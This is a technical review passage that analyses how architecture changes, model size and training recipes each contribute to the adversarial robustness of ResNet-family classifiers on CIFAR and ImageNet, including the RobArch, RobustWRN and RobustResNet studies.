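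Order can also change which network a greedy search produces. Widening the stages by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2 helped ResNet-50 but hurt the network with the new depths. A search that starts with depth therefore reaches 33.33% and rejects the width change. A search that starts with width keeps the width change, then adds the new depths because they raise the result from 32.04% to 32.83%. It ends half a point lower than the first search, even though every step was an improvement.

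Three width settings combined even less well. Separately, the factor of 1.5 gained 1.61 points, two groups gained 1.66, and a mixed bottleneck multiplier gained 0.83. Together they gained 0.61, less than any of them alone, though the combined network was about 4% smaller than ResNet-50.

Seven changes allow 128 combinations and 5,040 orders. Peng and colleagues trained 13 of those combinations: the baseline, the seven single changes and five more networks along their path. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages each change's contribution over every possible order. It gives 2.38 points to depth and 1.14 to grouping. Calculating it for all seven changes would require results from all 128 networks, and the answer would still depend on the choice of averaging rule. The path shows how to build a good network, but the gain at each step depends partly on the order in which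 Peng and colleagues made the changes.

### Scaling up to RobArch-M and RobArch-L

Peng and colleagues sized the larger networks at 46 and 104 million parameters to match XCiT, a family of transformers that then led the ImageNet leaderboard. The comparison of depth and width showed that adding depth worked best for the first increase and adding width for the second. So RobArch-M has depths of 7, 11, 18 and 1, about 1.4 times those of RobArch-S. RobArch-L keeps these depths and has outer widths of 512, 1,024, 2,016 and 4,032.

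The team also tried larger filters, which came last both times. In plain ResNet-50, 7×7 filters had raised accuracy from 30.43% to 34.67% while nearly tripling the number of parameters. In RobArch-M, they lowered it from 42.06% to 40.70%, despite adding 58 million parameters. Judged by the ResNet-50 test alone, larger filters would have looked like the most promising change.

### Assembling RobustResNet-A1 to A4

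Huang and colleagues assembled the RobustResNets in a single step by putting RobustResBlocks into the layouts that RobustScaling gives for about 5, 10, 20 and 40 billion operations. In stage $i$, with widening factor $W_i$, the middle convolution of each block has $32 \cdot 2^{\,i-1} \cdot W_i$ channels, and the block outputs twice as many. In A1, for example, the factors 5, 7 and 3 give 160, 448 and 384 channels in the middle and 320, 896 and 768 at the output.

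The table compares each network with a WRN that needs about the same computation. All the scores are for CIFAR-10 with the 100-epoch TRADES recipe, averaged over three seeds:

| Network | Middle channels per stage | Parameters (M) | AutoAttack (%) | WRN (parameters) | WRN AutoAttack (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 160, 448, 384 | 19.2 | 54.42 | WRN-28-10 (36.5M) | 51.66 | 2.76 |
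| A2 | 224, 576, 512 | 39.0 | 55.49 | WRN-34-12 (66.5M) | 51.97 | 3.52 |
| A3 | 256, 704, 640 | 75.9 | 55.84 | WRN-46-14 (128M) | 52.63 | 3.21 |
| A4 | 320, 896, 768 | 147 | 56.29 | WRN-70-16 (267M) | 52.80 | 3.49 |

Huang and colleagues estimate that the new block alone adds about 3 points to a WRN's AutoAttack accuracy, that better scaling alone adds about 2.5, and that both together add 3.5 or more. The separate gains sum to 5.5, about two points more than the combined gain. Even 3.5 is at the top of the table's range, and A1's lead is smaller than the gain they attribute to the block alone.

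Taken at face value, the estimates give the block 3 points and scaling 0.5 if the block comes first. If scaling comes first, it gets 2.5 points and the block gets 1.

Their PGD-20 scores allow a more direct check at the largest size. The new block had raised accuracy to 60.48% in the uniform layout of WRN-70-16. A4 uses the same block in the RobustScaling layout and scores 60.26%. Both networks need almost the same computation (39.3 and 39.4 billion operations), so the scaling rule added no robustness on this test once the new block was in place. On CIFAR-100, A4 is ahead by 0.37 points. The scaling rule also reduced the network from 270 to 147 million parameters. At this size, the two improvements largely substitute for each other in accuracy, and the main benefit of using both is a smaller network.

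Combining changes sometimes works better than making one alone. The RobustWRN team had failed to combine its best depth and width settings, but Huang and colleagues report that RobustScaling, which sets both at once, beat scaling depth alone by about 2 points and width alone by about 1. The test used a small network and the CW-40 attack.

The residual SE module and split convolutions may also have helped each other. With a reduction ratio of 64, the module added 0.28 points under PGD-20 to a plain bottleneck network, but 1.00 point after Huang and colleagues had split the convolutions. The evidence is mixed, because under CW-40 the module's gain was slightly smaller with split convolutions (0.84 points) than without them (0.98).

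### Picking winners, and the repeated runs of the Ra study

Selection can also make a single gain look too large. A network that wins a comparison usually has a good design and some luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next training run. In the RobArch study, the network with depths 5-8-13-1 had the highest PGD-10 score of the 36 layouts, but a three-stage network came within 0.09 points. If all 36 had been equally good and scores varied by 0.2 points between runs, the winner would still have finished about 0.4 points above the average.

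The Ra study provides a check on this because Peng and colleagues trained the network at each step three times and evaluated each trained network three times. Their path has the same depths and nearly the same parameter counts as the RobArch path, but it combines the depth and grouping steps and omits the step that removes the normalisation layer.

| Network after this step | RobArch, one run (%) | Ra, average (standard deviation) (%) | Gain in Ra (points) |
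|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.43 | 30.59 (0.15) | |
| Depth and width | 33.94 | 33.87 (0.10) | +3.28 |
| Stem | 34.86 | 34.90 (0.31) | +1.03 |
| SE | 36.61 | 36.43 (0.17) | +1.53 |
| SiLU | 39.48 | 39.65 (0.27) | +3.22 |
| No first batch normalisation | 39.88 | | |

The two columns never differ by more than 0.18 points, so luck can have inflated the RobArch path only slightly. All four gains in the Ra study are well above the variation between runs. The final RobArch step is less certain because its 0.40-point gain comes from comparing two single runs. With a standard deviation of 0.27 per run, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

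The shortfall also remains after averaging. The separate gains of the Ra changes sum to 12.77 points, but the combined gain is 9.06, or 71% of the sum. This share is higher than RobArch's, partly because the first step already combines depth and grouping.

Peng and colleagues chose designs by their scores on the ImageNet validation images and reported final results on the same images, using a subset of 5,000 for AutoAttack. Retraining cannot correct the resulting selection bias, but the bias is probably small because they had 50,000 images for choosing between designs.

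### One set of ImageNet networks under two names

The repeated runs cover only the small network under Fast-AT. For the fully trained ImageNet networks, the identical AutoAttack scores in the two papers are part of a wider match:

| RobArch name | Ra name | Parameters (M) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-S | Ra ResNet-50 | 26 | 70.17 | 44.14 |
| RobArch-M | Ra ResNet-101 | 46 | 71.88 | 46.26 |
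| RobArch-L | Ra WRN-101-2 | 104 | 73.44 | 48.94 |

The scores under 100-step PGD at three perturbation limits also match, bringing the total to 15 results that are identical to two decimal places. Retraining the same network usually changes its score by at least a tenth of a point, so the two papers must be describing the same trained networks.

The sizes of the published weight files fit this conclusion. The RobArch files that AnthonyPeng posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in *Upload pretrained weights*, are 209.7, 368.0 and 833.5 MB. The files that Peng and colleagues released for the three Ra networks are 210, 368 and 834 MB. Matching sizes show only that the networks have about the same number of parameters, so the identical scores are stronger evidence.

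The overlap extends to the single-change experiments. The Ra paper's full table of stem and block designs lists 20 changes to ResNet-50, and 17 of them have exactly the same scores as in the RobArch paper. The three new ones are the stems with overlapping patches. Counting the two papers as separate confirmations that SiLU or later downsampling helps on ImageNet would mostly count the same training runs twice. The CIFAR experiments and the repeated runs of the combined path are new evidence.

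The shared scores also make the networks slightly harder to rebuild. RobArch-S lacks the first batch normalisation layer in each block, but the published description of Ra ResNet-50 does not mention removing it. The score of 44.14% therefore probably comes from a network without that layer, so a copy built from the Ra description would differ slightly from the network that was tested.

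## How much of the gain is added capacity

On CIFAR-10, extra computation accounts for about half of WRN-34-R's lead over its baseline, while the RobustResNets keep a clear lead over networks that need the same computation. On ImageNet, RobArch-S has about as many parameters as ResNet-50 but needs 1.5 times the computation, which may explain a third of its advantage. The studies are hard to compare on this question because they use different measures of size.

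### Parameters, computation, memory and time

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, showed that the usual measures of efficiency can rank the same networks differently. They criticise treating a comparison as fair because the networks have the same number of parameters, even when one runs much more slowly. In one experiment, they enlarged a small vision transformer by either adding layers or widening the existing ones, and which option looked better depended on the efficiency measure.

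In a convolutional network, the measures disagree because early stages apply each weight at far more positions. Suppose a designer adds one output channel to a 3×3 convolution in WRN-34-10:

| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Input channels | 160 | 640 |
| Added weights | 9 × 160 = 1,440 | 9 × 640 = 5,760 |
| Positions in the feature map | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| Added multiplications per image | 1,474,560 | 368,640 |
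| Added output values to store | 1,024 | 64 |

The early channel adds a quarter as many weights as the late one, but four times as much computation and 16 times as much stored output. Training has to keep this output in memory because the backward pass uses it.

All four robust families move capacity out of the last stage, so a comparison at equal parameters favours them.

Running time is harder to compare. Dehghani and colleagues point out that FLOPs don't reflect how many operations must wait for earlier ones, while measured speed depends on the hardware and the code. Adversarial training also multiplies any difference in computation, because each attack step requires extra passes through the network.

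Even FLOP counts from different papers may not match. Huang and colleagues list 5.20 billion operations for WRN-28-10 in the RobustResNet study. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) lists 10.49 billion for a network it calls WRN-24-10. That is about double, probably because the 2026 paper counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations.

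It is safer to match networks on one measure and report another separately. *GRAPE* (2026), which proposes a way to grow a network during adversarial training, compares its networks with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at equal or nearly equal FLOPs and reports the parameter ratio separately.

### WRN-34-R and its baseline

In the RobustWRN study, Huang and colleagues matched networks by parameters. They widened WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-12 so that WRN-34-R would have a baseline of its own size. But WRN-34-R needs twice as much computation, as a count by stage shows:

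| Stage | Parameters, WRN-34-12 (M) | Parameters, WRN-34-R (M) | Computation, WRN-34-12 (billion) | Computation, WRN-34-R (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| Second | 12.7 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Third | 50.7 | 24.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Whole network | 66.5 | 68.1 | 9.6 | 19.1 |

Narrowing the third stage removes 26 million weights but only 1.7 billion operations. Widening the first and second stages adds 28 million weights and 11.2 billion operations.

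Against this baseline, WRN-34-R gained 0.85 points of AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with SAT, 1.63 with TRADES and 1.27 with MART. In the RobustResNet study, Huang and colleagues trained WRN-34-R again alongside several standard WRNs, which allows a comparison at roughly equal computation. They grouped it with WRN-34-12, but the nearest network in computation is WRN-46-14, at 18.6 billion operations. On CIFAR-10, WRN-34-R leads WRN-34-12 by 1.26 points and WRN-46-14 by 0.60. On CIFAR-100, it leads WRN-34-12 by 0.84 points and WRN-46-14 by 0.03.

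WRN-46-14 has 128 million parameters, nearly twice as many as WRN-34-R. At equal computation, the main benefit of the RobustWRN layout at this size is therefore a smaller network. The layout also improves robustness modestly on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100.

The smaller members of the family are better evidence for the design. The 10-10-4 network beat WRN-34-10 with less computation. A version with all widths halved has 4.27 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as WRN-34-10, and uses less than a fifth of the computation. It reached 54.07% accuracy under PGD-20, about two points above WRN-34-10. These results come from single training runs and a weak attack, but added capacity cannot explain a gain by a network with fewer parameters and less computation.

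One reason the team gave for rejecting the combined depth and width settings was that they needed more FLOPs, in one case twice as many as WRN-34-10, even though WRN-34-R needs almost three times as many as WRN-34-10.

### RobustResNets at equal computation

The RobustResNet study matched networks by FLOPs, which is a stricter test for designs that favour early stages. The table below extends the earlier comparison of RobustResNets and WRNs to CIFAR-100, using the same TRADES recipe. It also adds WRN-34-R and three networks found by automated searches for robust architectures (RobNet, RACL and AdvRush).

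| Network | Computation (billion) | Parameters (M) | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | 5.10 | 33.3 | 47.48 | 23.69 |
| RACL | 4.93 | 32.5 | 51.37 | 25.65 |
| WRN-28-10 | 5.20 | 36.5 | 51.66 | 25.26 |
| AdvRush | 4.97 | 32.6 | 52.90 | 25.27 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 5.11 | 19.2 | 54.42 | 26.75 |
| WRN-34-12 | 9.60 | 66.5 | 51.97 | 25.47 |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 10.8 | 39.0 | 55.49 | 27.68 |
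| WRN-46-14 | 18.6 | 128 | 52.63 | 26.28 |
| WRN-34-R | 19.1 | 68.1 | 53.23 | 26.31 |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 19.9 | 75.9 | 55.84 | 28.48 |
| WRN-70-16 | 38.8 | 267 | 52.80 | 26.12 |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 39.4 | 147 | 56.29 | 29.00 |

Scaling WRN-28-10 up to WRN-70-16 multiplies both parameters and computation by more than seven and adds 1.14 points on CIFAR-10. Changing the design at equal computation adds 2.76 points at the low end of the computation range and 3.49 at the high end. A1 beats WRN-70-16 by 1.62 points with a fourteenth of the parameters, so neither parameter count nor computation can explain its robustness.

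The 2026 paper on noise and bilateral filters offers a way to express such gaps. It fits a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of FLOPs, then calculates how much computation each method would need for the same accuracy. Applied to the four standard WRNs on CIFAR-10, the method gives about 0.4 points for each doubling of computation. At that rate, a WRN would need almost a hundred times A1's computation to match its score. Nobody should take that number literally, since it lies far beyond the largest network tested, but it shows how little plain growth achieves with this recipe. (With a stronger recipe, the step from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 is worth 2.57 points.)

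Matching the models by parameter count instead would have made the RobustResNets look even better. A2 has about as many parameters as WRN-28-10 and scores 3.83 points higher, but it needs twice the computation.

The advantage at equal computation also holds with other training losses, though its size varies. Under PGD-20, A1 leads WRN-28-10 by 5.18 points with SAT, 2.84 with TRADES and 1.65 with MART. A4 leads WRN-70-16 by 4.89, 3.48 and 3.73 points with the same three losses, respectively.

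The paper's text gives A4 39.4 million parameters, but its tables give 147 million. The smaller number is A4's computation in billions of operations, evidently copied by mistake. The larger number fits the same passage's comparison, in which A4 has 120 million fewer parameters than WRN-70-16.

Although A1 and WRN-28-10 use equal FLOPs, training A1 should take several times as much memory at the same batch size, because its convolutions produce more output values. For one image, the convolutions in A1's blocks produce about 16 million values, compared with about 2.3 million for those in WRN-28-10's blocks. A1's total is higher because it has 35 blocks, most of them at high resolution, and each outputs twice as many channels as its middle layer has.

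A1 is probably slower too. Its hierarchical convolutions process their slices one after another, so an image passes through more than 300 convolutions in sequence, compared with about 25 in WRN-28-10. The study's tables list parameters and FLOPs but omit memory use and running time, the two measures on which A1 is likely to do worst.

### What RobArch's parameter budget leaves out

RobArch's fixed parameter budgets do not limit how much computation a network uses. Peng and colleagues plot computation when they compare networks with different numbers of stages, but they do not report computation or speed for the three finished networks.

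The first step on the path to RobArch-S changes ResNet-50's stage depths from 3-4-6-3 to 5-8-13-1, adding 11 blocks overall. In ResNet-50, each block after the first in any stage needs about 0.22 billion operations, so the change increases computation by 2.4 billion operations, or 59%, even though the number of parameters hardly changes.

The published layouts allow a similar count for RobArch-S and RobArch-L, and the same layouts reproduce the stated parameter totals. For images of 224×224 pixels, counting a multiplication and its addition as one operation, the figures are:

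| Network | Parameters (M) | Computation (billion) | PGD-10 after Fast-AT (%) | AutoAttack after full training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 4.1 | 30.43 | 34.96 |
| ResNet-50 with depths 5-8-13-1 | 26 | 6.5 | 33.33 | |
| RobArch-S | 26 | 6.2 | 39.88 | 44.14 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 7.8 | 33.90 | 39.78 |
| WRN-101-2 | 127 | 22.8 | 36.23 | 42.00 |
| RobArch-L | 104 | 25.5 | 43.81 | 48.94 |

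Size matters more here than on CIFAR. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 adds 4.82 points of AutoAttack accuracy for less than twice the parameters and computation. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of computation between these two networks, a standard ResNet with RobArch-S's 6.2 billion operations would score about 38%. RobArch-S would lead that network by about six points, compared with its 9.18-point lead over ResNet-50.

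The depth rule does much worse on this test. By the same method, a standard ResNet with 6.5 billion operations would reach about 32.9% after Fast-AT, only 0.4 points below the 5-8-13-1 network. Most of the 2.90 points that Peng and colleagues credited to the new depths may therefore come from extra computation. The estimate is rough because it relies on single training runs. ResNet-101 also puts all its additional blocks in the third stage, so it already follows part of the rule. Still, the 5-8-13-1 network has far fewer parameters than ResNet-101, which needs 45 million to reach a similar score.

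The comparison between RobArch-L and WRN-101-2 is the clearest evidence that the design changes together improve robustness. RobArch-L needs 12% more computation and has 18% fewer parameters, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack is 6.94 points higher. The extra computation cannot plausibly explain a gain of that size.

On ImageNet, architecture can clearly affect robustness even when models differ little in parameters and FLOPs. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compares versions of ConvNeXt and the vision transformer that are similar on both measures. With the same basic training, ConvNeXt-T reached 37.1% accuracy against AutoAttack and the transformer ViT-S reached 31.8%. Replacing the transformer's patch-based stem with a few convolutions raised its accuracy to 34.4% and hardly changed its size.

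### Larger kernels

In the RobArch search, Peng and colleagues let the parameter count grow freely only when they varied kernel size, the width of a convolution's filters. Using 7×7 filters raised ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD-10 to 34.67%, but it also tripled the network's parameters and its computation, which reached about 12.3 billion operations. With 5×5 filters, the network scored 32.77% and had 45.7 million parameters.

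Enlarging a ResNet the ordinary way, by adding layers, works at least as well as enlarging its filters. ResNet-101, with 45 million parameters, scored 33.90%, more than the network of the same size with 5×5 filters. ResNet-152, with 60 million, scored 35.85%, more than the 76-million-parameter network with 7×7 filters. The apparent benefit of larger filters is therefore no more than one would expect from added capacity.

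This fits the later tests on RobArch-M and RobArch-L, where every option had the same parameter budget and larger filters came last.

The RobustResNet study reached a similar conclusion on small images. Huang and colleagues tested 64 networks, covering every combination of 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 filters across the three stages, and found that larger filters did not generally help, despite their extra weights. When they enlarged the images, larger filters began to improve robustness noticeably at 128×128 pixels, but accuracy at every filter size was lower than on the original images, so they kept 3×3 filters.

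Widening the stem, in contrast, adds only about 2% to ResNet-50's computation and even less to its parameter count, so very little of the resulting gain can come from added size.

### A network designed for clean images

Even if size does not explain most of RobArch's lead over ResNet-50, the gain could come from better network design in general rather than from anything specific to robustness. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, while RobArch's depth pattern, later downsampling and SE module positions come from RegNet, a 2020 family designed for clean accuracy.

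Peng and colleagues trained several RegNets with Fast-AT. RegNetY-8GF, which has 39 million parameters and needs about 8 billion operations, reached 40.15% accuracy under PGD-10. This off-the-shelf network falls between RobArch-S (26 million parameters, 39.88%) and RobArch-M (46 million, 42.06%) in both size and accuracy. Peng and colleagues repeat these results in the Ra paper, but in its discussion they mention only RegNetX-8GF, a version without SE that scored 36.89%.

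The smaller RegNetY-3.2GF, with 19 million parameters, scored 34.82%. Interpolating between the two RegNetYs gives about 37% at RobArch-S's parameter count and between 38% and 39% at its compute level. RobArch-S therefore leads a comparable RegNetY by one to three points, compared with its 9.45-point lead over ResNet-50.

The activation function could account for all of that remaining lead. RegNetY uses ReLU, and RobArch-S with ReLU scored 36.61%, about the same as a RegNetY with the same number of parameters. Peng and colleagues then replaced ReLU with SiLU, which added 2.87 points. Much of what the RobArch search found under adversarial training seems to match choices that RegNet's designers had already made for clean images.

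A good classifier does not always become robust when trained on adversarial examples. EfficientNet-B5 is a strong design for clean images and already includes SE and SiLU, but it scored only 33.26% with 30 million parameters. Fast-AT may suit some networks better than others. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T scored 18.49% and 10.51%, which Peng and colleagues attribute mainly to the different optimisers and learning rates that such networks usually need.

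The newer designs, RobArch-S and RegNetY-8GF, classify clean images more accurately than ResNet-50 and also keep a larger share of that accuracy under attack. Their robust accuracy is 64% and 63% of their clean accuracy, compared with 54% for ResNet-50. WRN-101-2 has nearly the same clean accuracy as RobArch-S (61.63% against 62.27%), but its ratio is only 59%. RegNetY-8GF has this advantage even though RegNet's designers had not aimed for it.

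*NERO-Net* (2026), which uses an evolutionary search to design robust networks, criticizes the RobustWRN and RobustResNet studies for examining only adversarially trained networks, arguing that this makes it difficult to assess how robust an architecture is in itself. The objection matters less for anyone who intends to use adversarial training anyway. The RobArch study has the same limitation, which could have been reduced by also training its networks on clean images alone. If RobArch-S had beaten ResNet-50 by a similar margin after clean training, the study's design rules would look like general advice for building classifiers. A much smaller margin would have been evidence that the rules help specifically against attacks.

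## How much of the gain is the training recipe

On CIFAR-10, improvements in training have raised robust accuracy several times as much as improvements in architecture have. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers raised the AutoAttack accuracy of WRN-28-10 from about 51% to 67% without changing its depth or width. The robust families also score higher with better training recipes, but in most comparisons their lead over plain WRNs shrinks.

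### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) writes it as

$$\mathrm{Loss}_w(x,y) = \mathrm{Xent}(f(x,w),y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

where $w$ is the network's weights, Xent is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.0005, a single update shrinks the weights by 0.005%, ignoring momentum.

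Such a small effect is easy to overlook. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings behind 21 published methods for CIFAR-10 and found three different values of weight decay. Nine methods used 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. They then trained two WRNs with SAT at each value:

| Weight decay | WRN-34-10, clean (%) | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack (%) | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack (%) | Gain from doubling the width (points) |
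|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 46.43 | 47.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 48.72 | 49.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 52.19 | 53.26 | 1.07 |

Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10 by 3.47 points and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged, so someone who tuned weight decay on clean images would have missed the improvement. With TRADES, the same change added 2.89 points.

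Both the RobustWRN and the RobustResNet studies used a weight decay of 0.0002 in their baseline recipes, which affects how their results compare with other work. Pang and colleagues' plain WRN-34-10 reached 52.19% with SAT, while WRN-34-R reached 50.03% and Ra WRN-70-16, which is almost six times as large, reached 52.13%. A better weight decay can therefore match or exceed what a redesigned network gains over its own baseline. Weight decay can also change the result of an architecture comparison. Doubling the width adds almost nothing at 0.0002 but about a point at 0.0005, as the last column shows.

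Pang and colleagues also found smaller gains. Label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one, added 0.55 points to WRN-34-10, and the smooth activation function Softplus added 0.51. Together they added 0.82, less than the 1.06 their separate gains sum to, so training improvements overlap as architectural ones do.

### Early stopping, weight averaging and CutMix

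Weight decay matters partly because adversarially trained networks overfit. In one run in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached its best validation result at epoch 86 of 400. Its accuracy against AutoAttack fell from 54.57% at that epoch to 44.89% at the end. The usual remedy is early stopping, which uses the network saved at the best epoch. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tested Cutout and mixup, two common ways of altering the training images, and found that neither did better than early stopping alone.

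Weight averaging gave a more useful improvement. During training, the program keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, and updates it after every step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.995$, the weights from 200 steps ago still count 37% as much as the current ones. The averaged copy classifies the test images. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, found that averaging added 1.41 points to a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone, slightly more than the 1.11 points they gained by replacing SAT with TRADES. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so it matters less exactly when you stop training.

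CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels to match. Its benefit depends on weight averaging. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that CutMix keeps robust accuracy from falling late in training. Training then produces many versions of the network that are equally accurate but make different mistakes, and averaging their weights works much like combining their predictions. Averaging helps less when a network overfits, because its later versions are worse. An earlier version of the paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), reports 54.44% robust accuracy for WRN-28-10 with weight averaging and ordinary cropping. The published score with CutMix is 57.50%.

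### Extra photographs and generated images

Adding training images helps even more. One widely used set contains 500,000 photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, labeled by an ordinary classifier. Adding them raised Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 from 50.80% to 58.41% with SAT, each averaged over ten training runs. The choice of photographs also matters. When the team repeated the selection with a different classifier, 500,000 images gave 59.12%, while 200,000 gave 57.29% and a million gave 58.89%. The million-image set probably includes more pictures that do not belong to any CIFAR-10 class.

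Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, avoid the need for outside photographs. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and images from a diffusion model called EDM. They kept the length of an epoch at 50,000 images however many generated images were available, so the gains below did not require more training steps:

| Generated images available | AutoAttack at best epoch (%) | AutoAttack at last epoch (%) |
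|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

The first 500,000 images add more than eight points and remove the overfitting. Beyond a million, more images add little unless training is also longer. With 20 million images and larger batches, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. On CIFAR-10 alone, extending it from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result by more than a point.

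Generated images also reduce the benefit of some older training techniques. CutMix lowered accuracy by 0.54 points when Wang and colleagues combined it with a million generated images. Similarly, weight averaging added only 0.73 points in Gowal and colleagues' experiments with extra photographs, about half what it added without them.

The published scores for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 show how far training alone can take one layout:

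| Training | Robust accuracy (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 50.80 | Gowal and colleagues |
| TRADES | 51.91 | Gowal and colleagues |
| Weight averaging, ordinary cropping | 54.44 | *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* |
| Weight averaging and CutMix | 57.50 | Rebuffi and colleagues |
| TRADES, weight averaging, 500,000 photographs | 62.80 | Gowal and colleagues |
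| 1 million generated images, 400 epochs | 63.35 | Wang and colleagues |
| 20 million generated images, 2,400 epochs | 67.31 | Wang and colleagues |

The first three scores come from a combination of AutoAttack's main components and one other attack. Gowal and colleagues checked this combination on two networks, where it gave nearly the same results as AutoAttack. A small part of the rise comes from the architecture, because Gowal and colleagues replaced ReLU with SiLU in their best networks, as Wang and colleagues did in theirs. In separate tests, Gowal and colleagues found that SiLU added 0.80 points without extra photographs and 1.13 with them.

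### RobustResNets under three recipes

In the RobustResNet study, Huang and colleagues ran their longer recipe in two versions, one with CutMix and one with 500,000 extra photographs. Alongside the plain TRADES results, the AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 are:

| Recipe | WRN-28-10 (%) | A1 (%) | Lead (points) | WRN-70-16 (%) | A4 (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 100 epochs | 51.66 | 54.42 | 2.76 | 52.80 | 56.29 | 3.49 |
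| Longer recipe with CutMix | 57.50 | 59.39 | 1.89 | 60.07 | 61.10 | 1.03 |
| Longer recipe with 500,000 photographs | 62.80 | 63.70 | 0.90 | | | |

A1's lead falls by two-thirds between the first row and the last. With the plain recipe, A1 makes 5.7% fewer errors under attack than WRN-28-10, but with the extra photographs it makes only 2.4% fewer, so having fewer errors left to correct explains only part of the fall.

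A1's leaderboard entry (63.70%) is 12.04 points higher than the weakest score in the first three columns of results (51.66%). The training recipe accounts for 11.14 of those points if it changes first, and 9.28 if the architecture changes first. The architecture accounts for the remaining 0.90 or 2.76 points, which is between 7% and 23% of the rise.

The better recipe also makes large WRNs more competitive. A1 beat WRN-70-16 under plain TRADES but trails it by 0.68 points under the longer recipe with CutMix. A2, which had led WRN-70-16 by 2.69 points, now roughly matches it (60.00% against 60.07%). A2 is still much smaller and uses about a quarter of the computation, so the design is now more useful for saving resources than for raising the highest attainable score. One reason large WRNs catch up is that the better recipe more than doubles what WRNs gain from extra size, while going from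 A1 to A4 adds about as much as before (1.71 points instead of 1.87).

Only the first row is a controlled comparison, because one team trained both networks with the same settings and three seeds. In the other rows, the WRN scores come from other teams. Rebuffi and colleagues, whose method Huang and colleagues adapted, reported the 57.50% and 60.07%, and Gowal and colleagues reported the 62.80%.

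The two training runs in the third row differ in several details. With extra photographs, Gowal and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, used batches of 1,024 images and set $\tau$ to 0.995. Huang and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold after two-thirds of training, used batches of 512 and set $\tau$ to 0.999. The WRN also used SiLU, while the standard RobustResBlock uses ReLU. If A1 kept ReLU in this run, the plain WRN had an architectural improvement that A1 lacked. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.13 points from SiLU, which is more than A1's lead over the WRN.

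Other published scores show how much this choice of baseline matters. Huang and colleagues list four results for the same network, WRN-28-10, with the same 500,000 extra photographs: 59.53%, 60.04%, 62.50% and 62.80%. A1 leads the lowest by 4.17 points and the highest by 0.90. Their table includes the strongest of these baselines, so A1's small lead over it is more informative than a large lead over an older recipe would be.

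### WRN-34-R and an independent repeat

The RobustWRN study provides a cleaner test because Huang and colleagues trained both networks themselves under every recipe. For extra data they used robust self-training (RST), which builds on TRADES and adds the same 500,000 photographs. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best point in training, with the gain at the last epoch for comparison:

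| Training | WRN-34-12 (%) | WRN-34-R (%) | Gain at best point | Gain at last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 49.18 | 50.03 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| TRADES | 51.83 | 53.46 | 1.63 | 2.42 |
| MART | 51.21 | 52.48 | 1.27 | 2.22 |
| RST, 500,000 photographs | 60.96 | 61.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The gain is smallest, at 0.60 points, with the extra photographs, but for RST the team also raised weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005, trained for 400 epochs instead of 100 and used a cosine schedule. The two networks in each row share a recipe, so the comparison between them is fair, though the table can't show which training change reduced the gain.

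The last column fits the PGD-20 evidence that a smaller last stage limits overfitting, except with SAT. With TRADES and MART, the redesigned network's advantage grows after the best point. With RST, neither network loses more than 0.07 points and the gain stays the same, probably because the extra images already prevent overfitting.

Weight averaging then raised WRN-34-R from 61.56% to 62.54%. This 0.98-point gain is larger than the 0.60 points from redesigning the network. The team did not report WRN-34-12 with weight averaging, so subtracting its 60.96% from 62.54% would wrongly credit the architecture with both gains.

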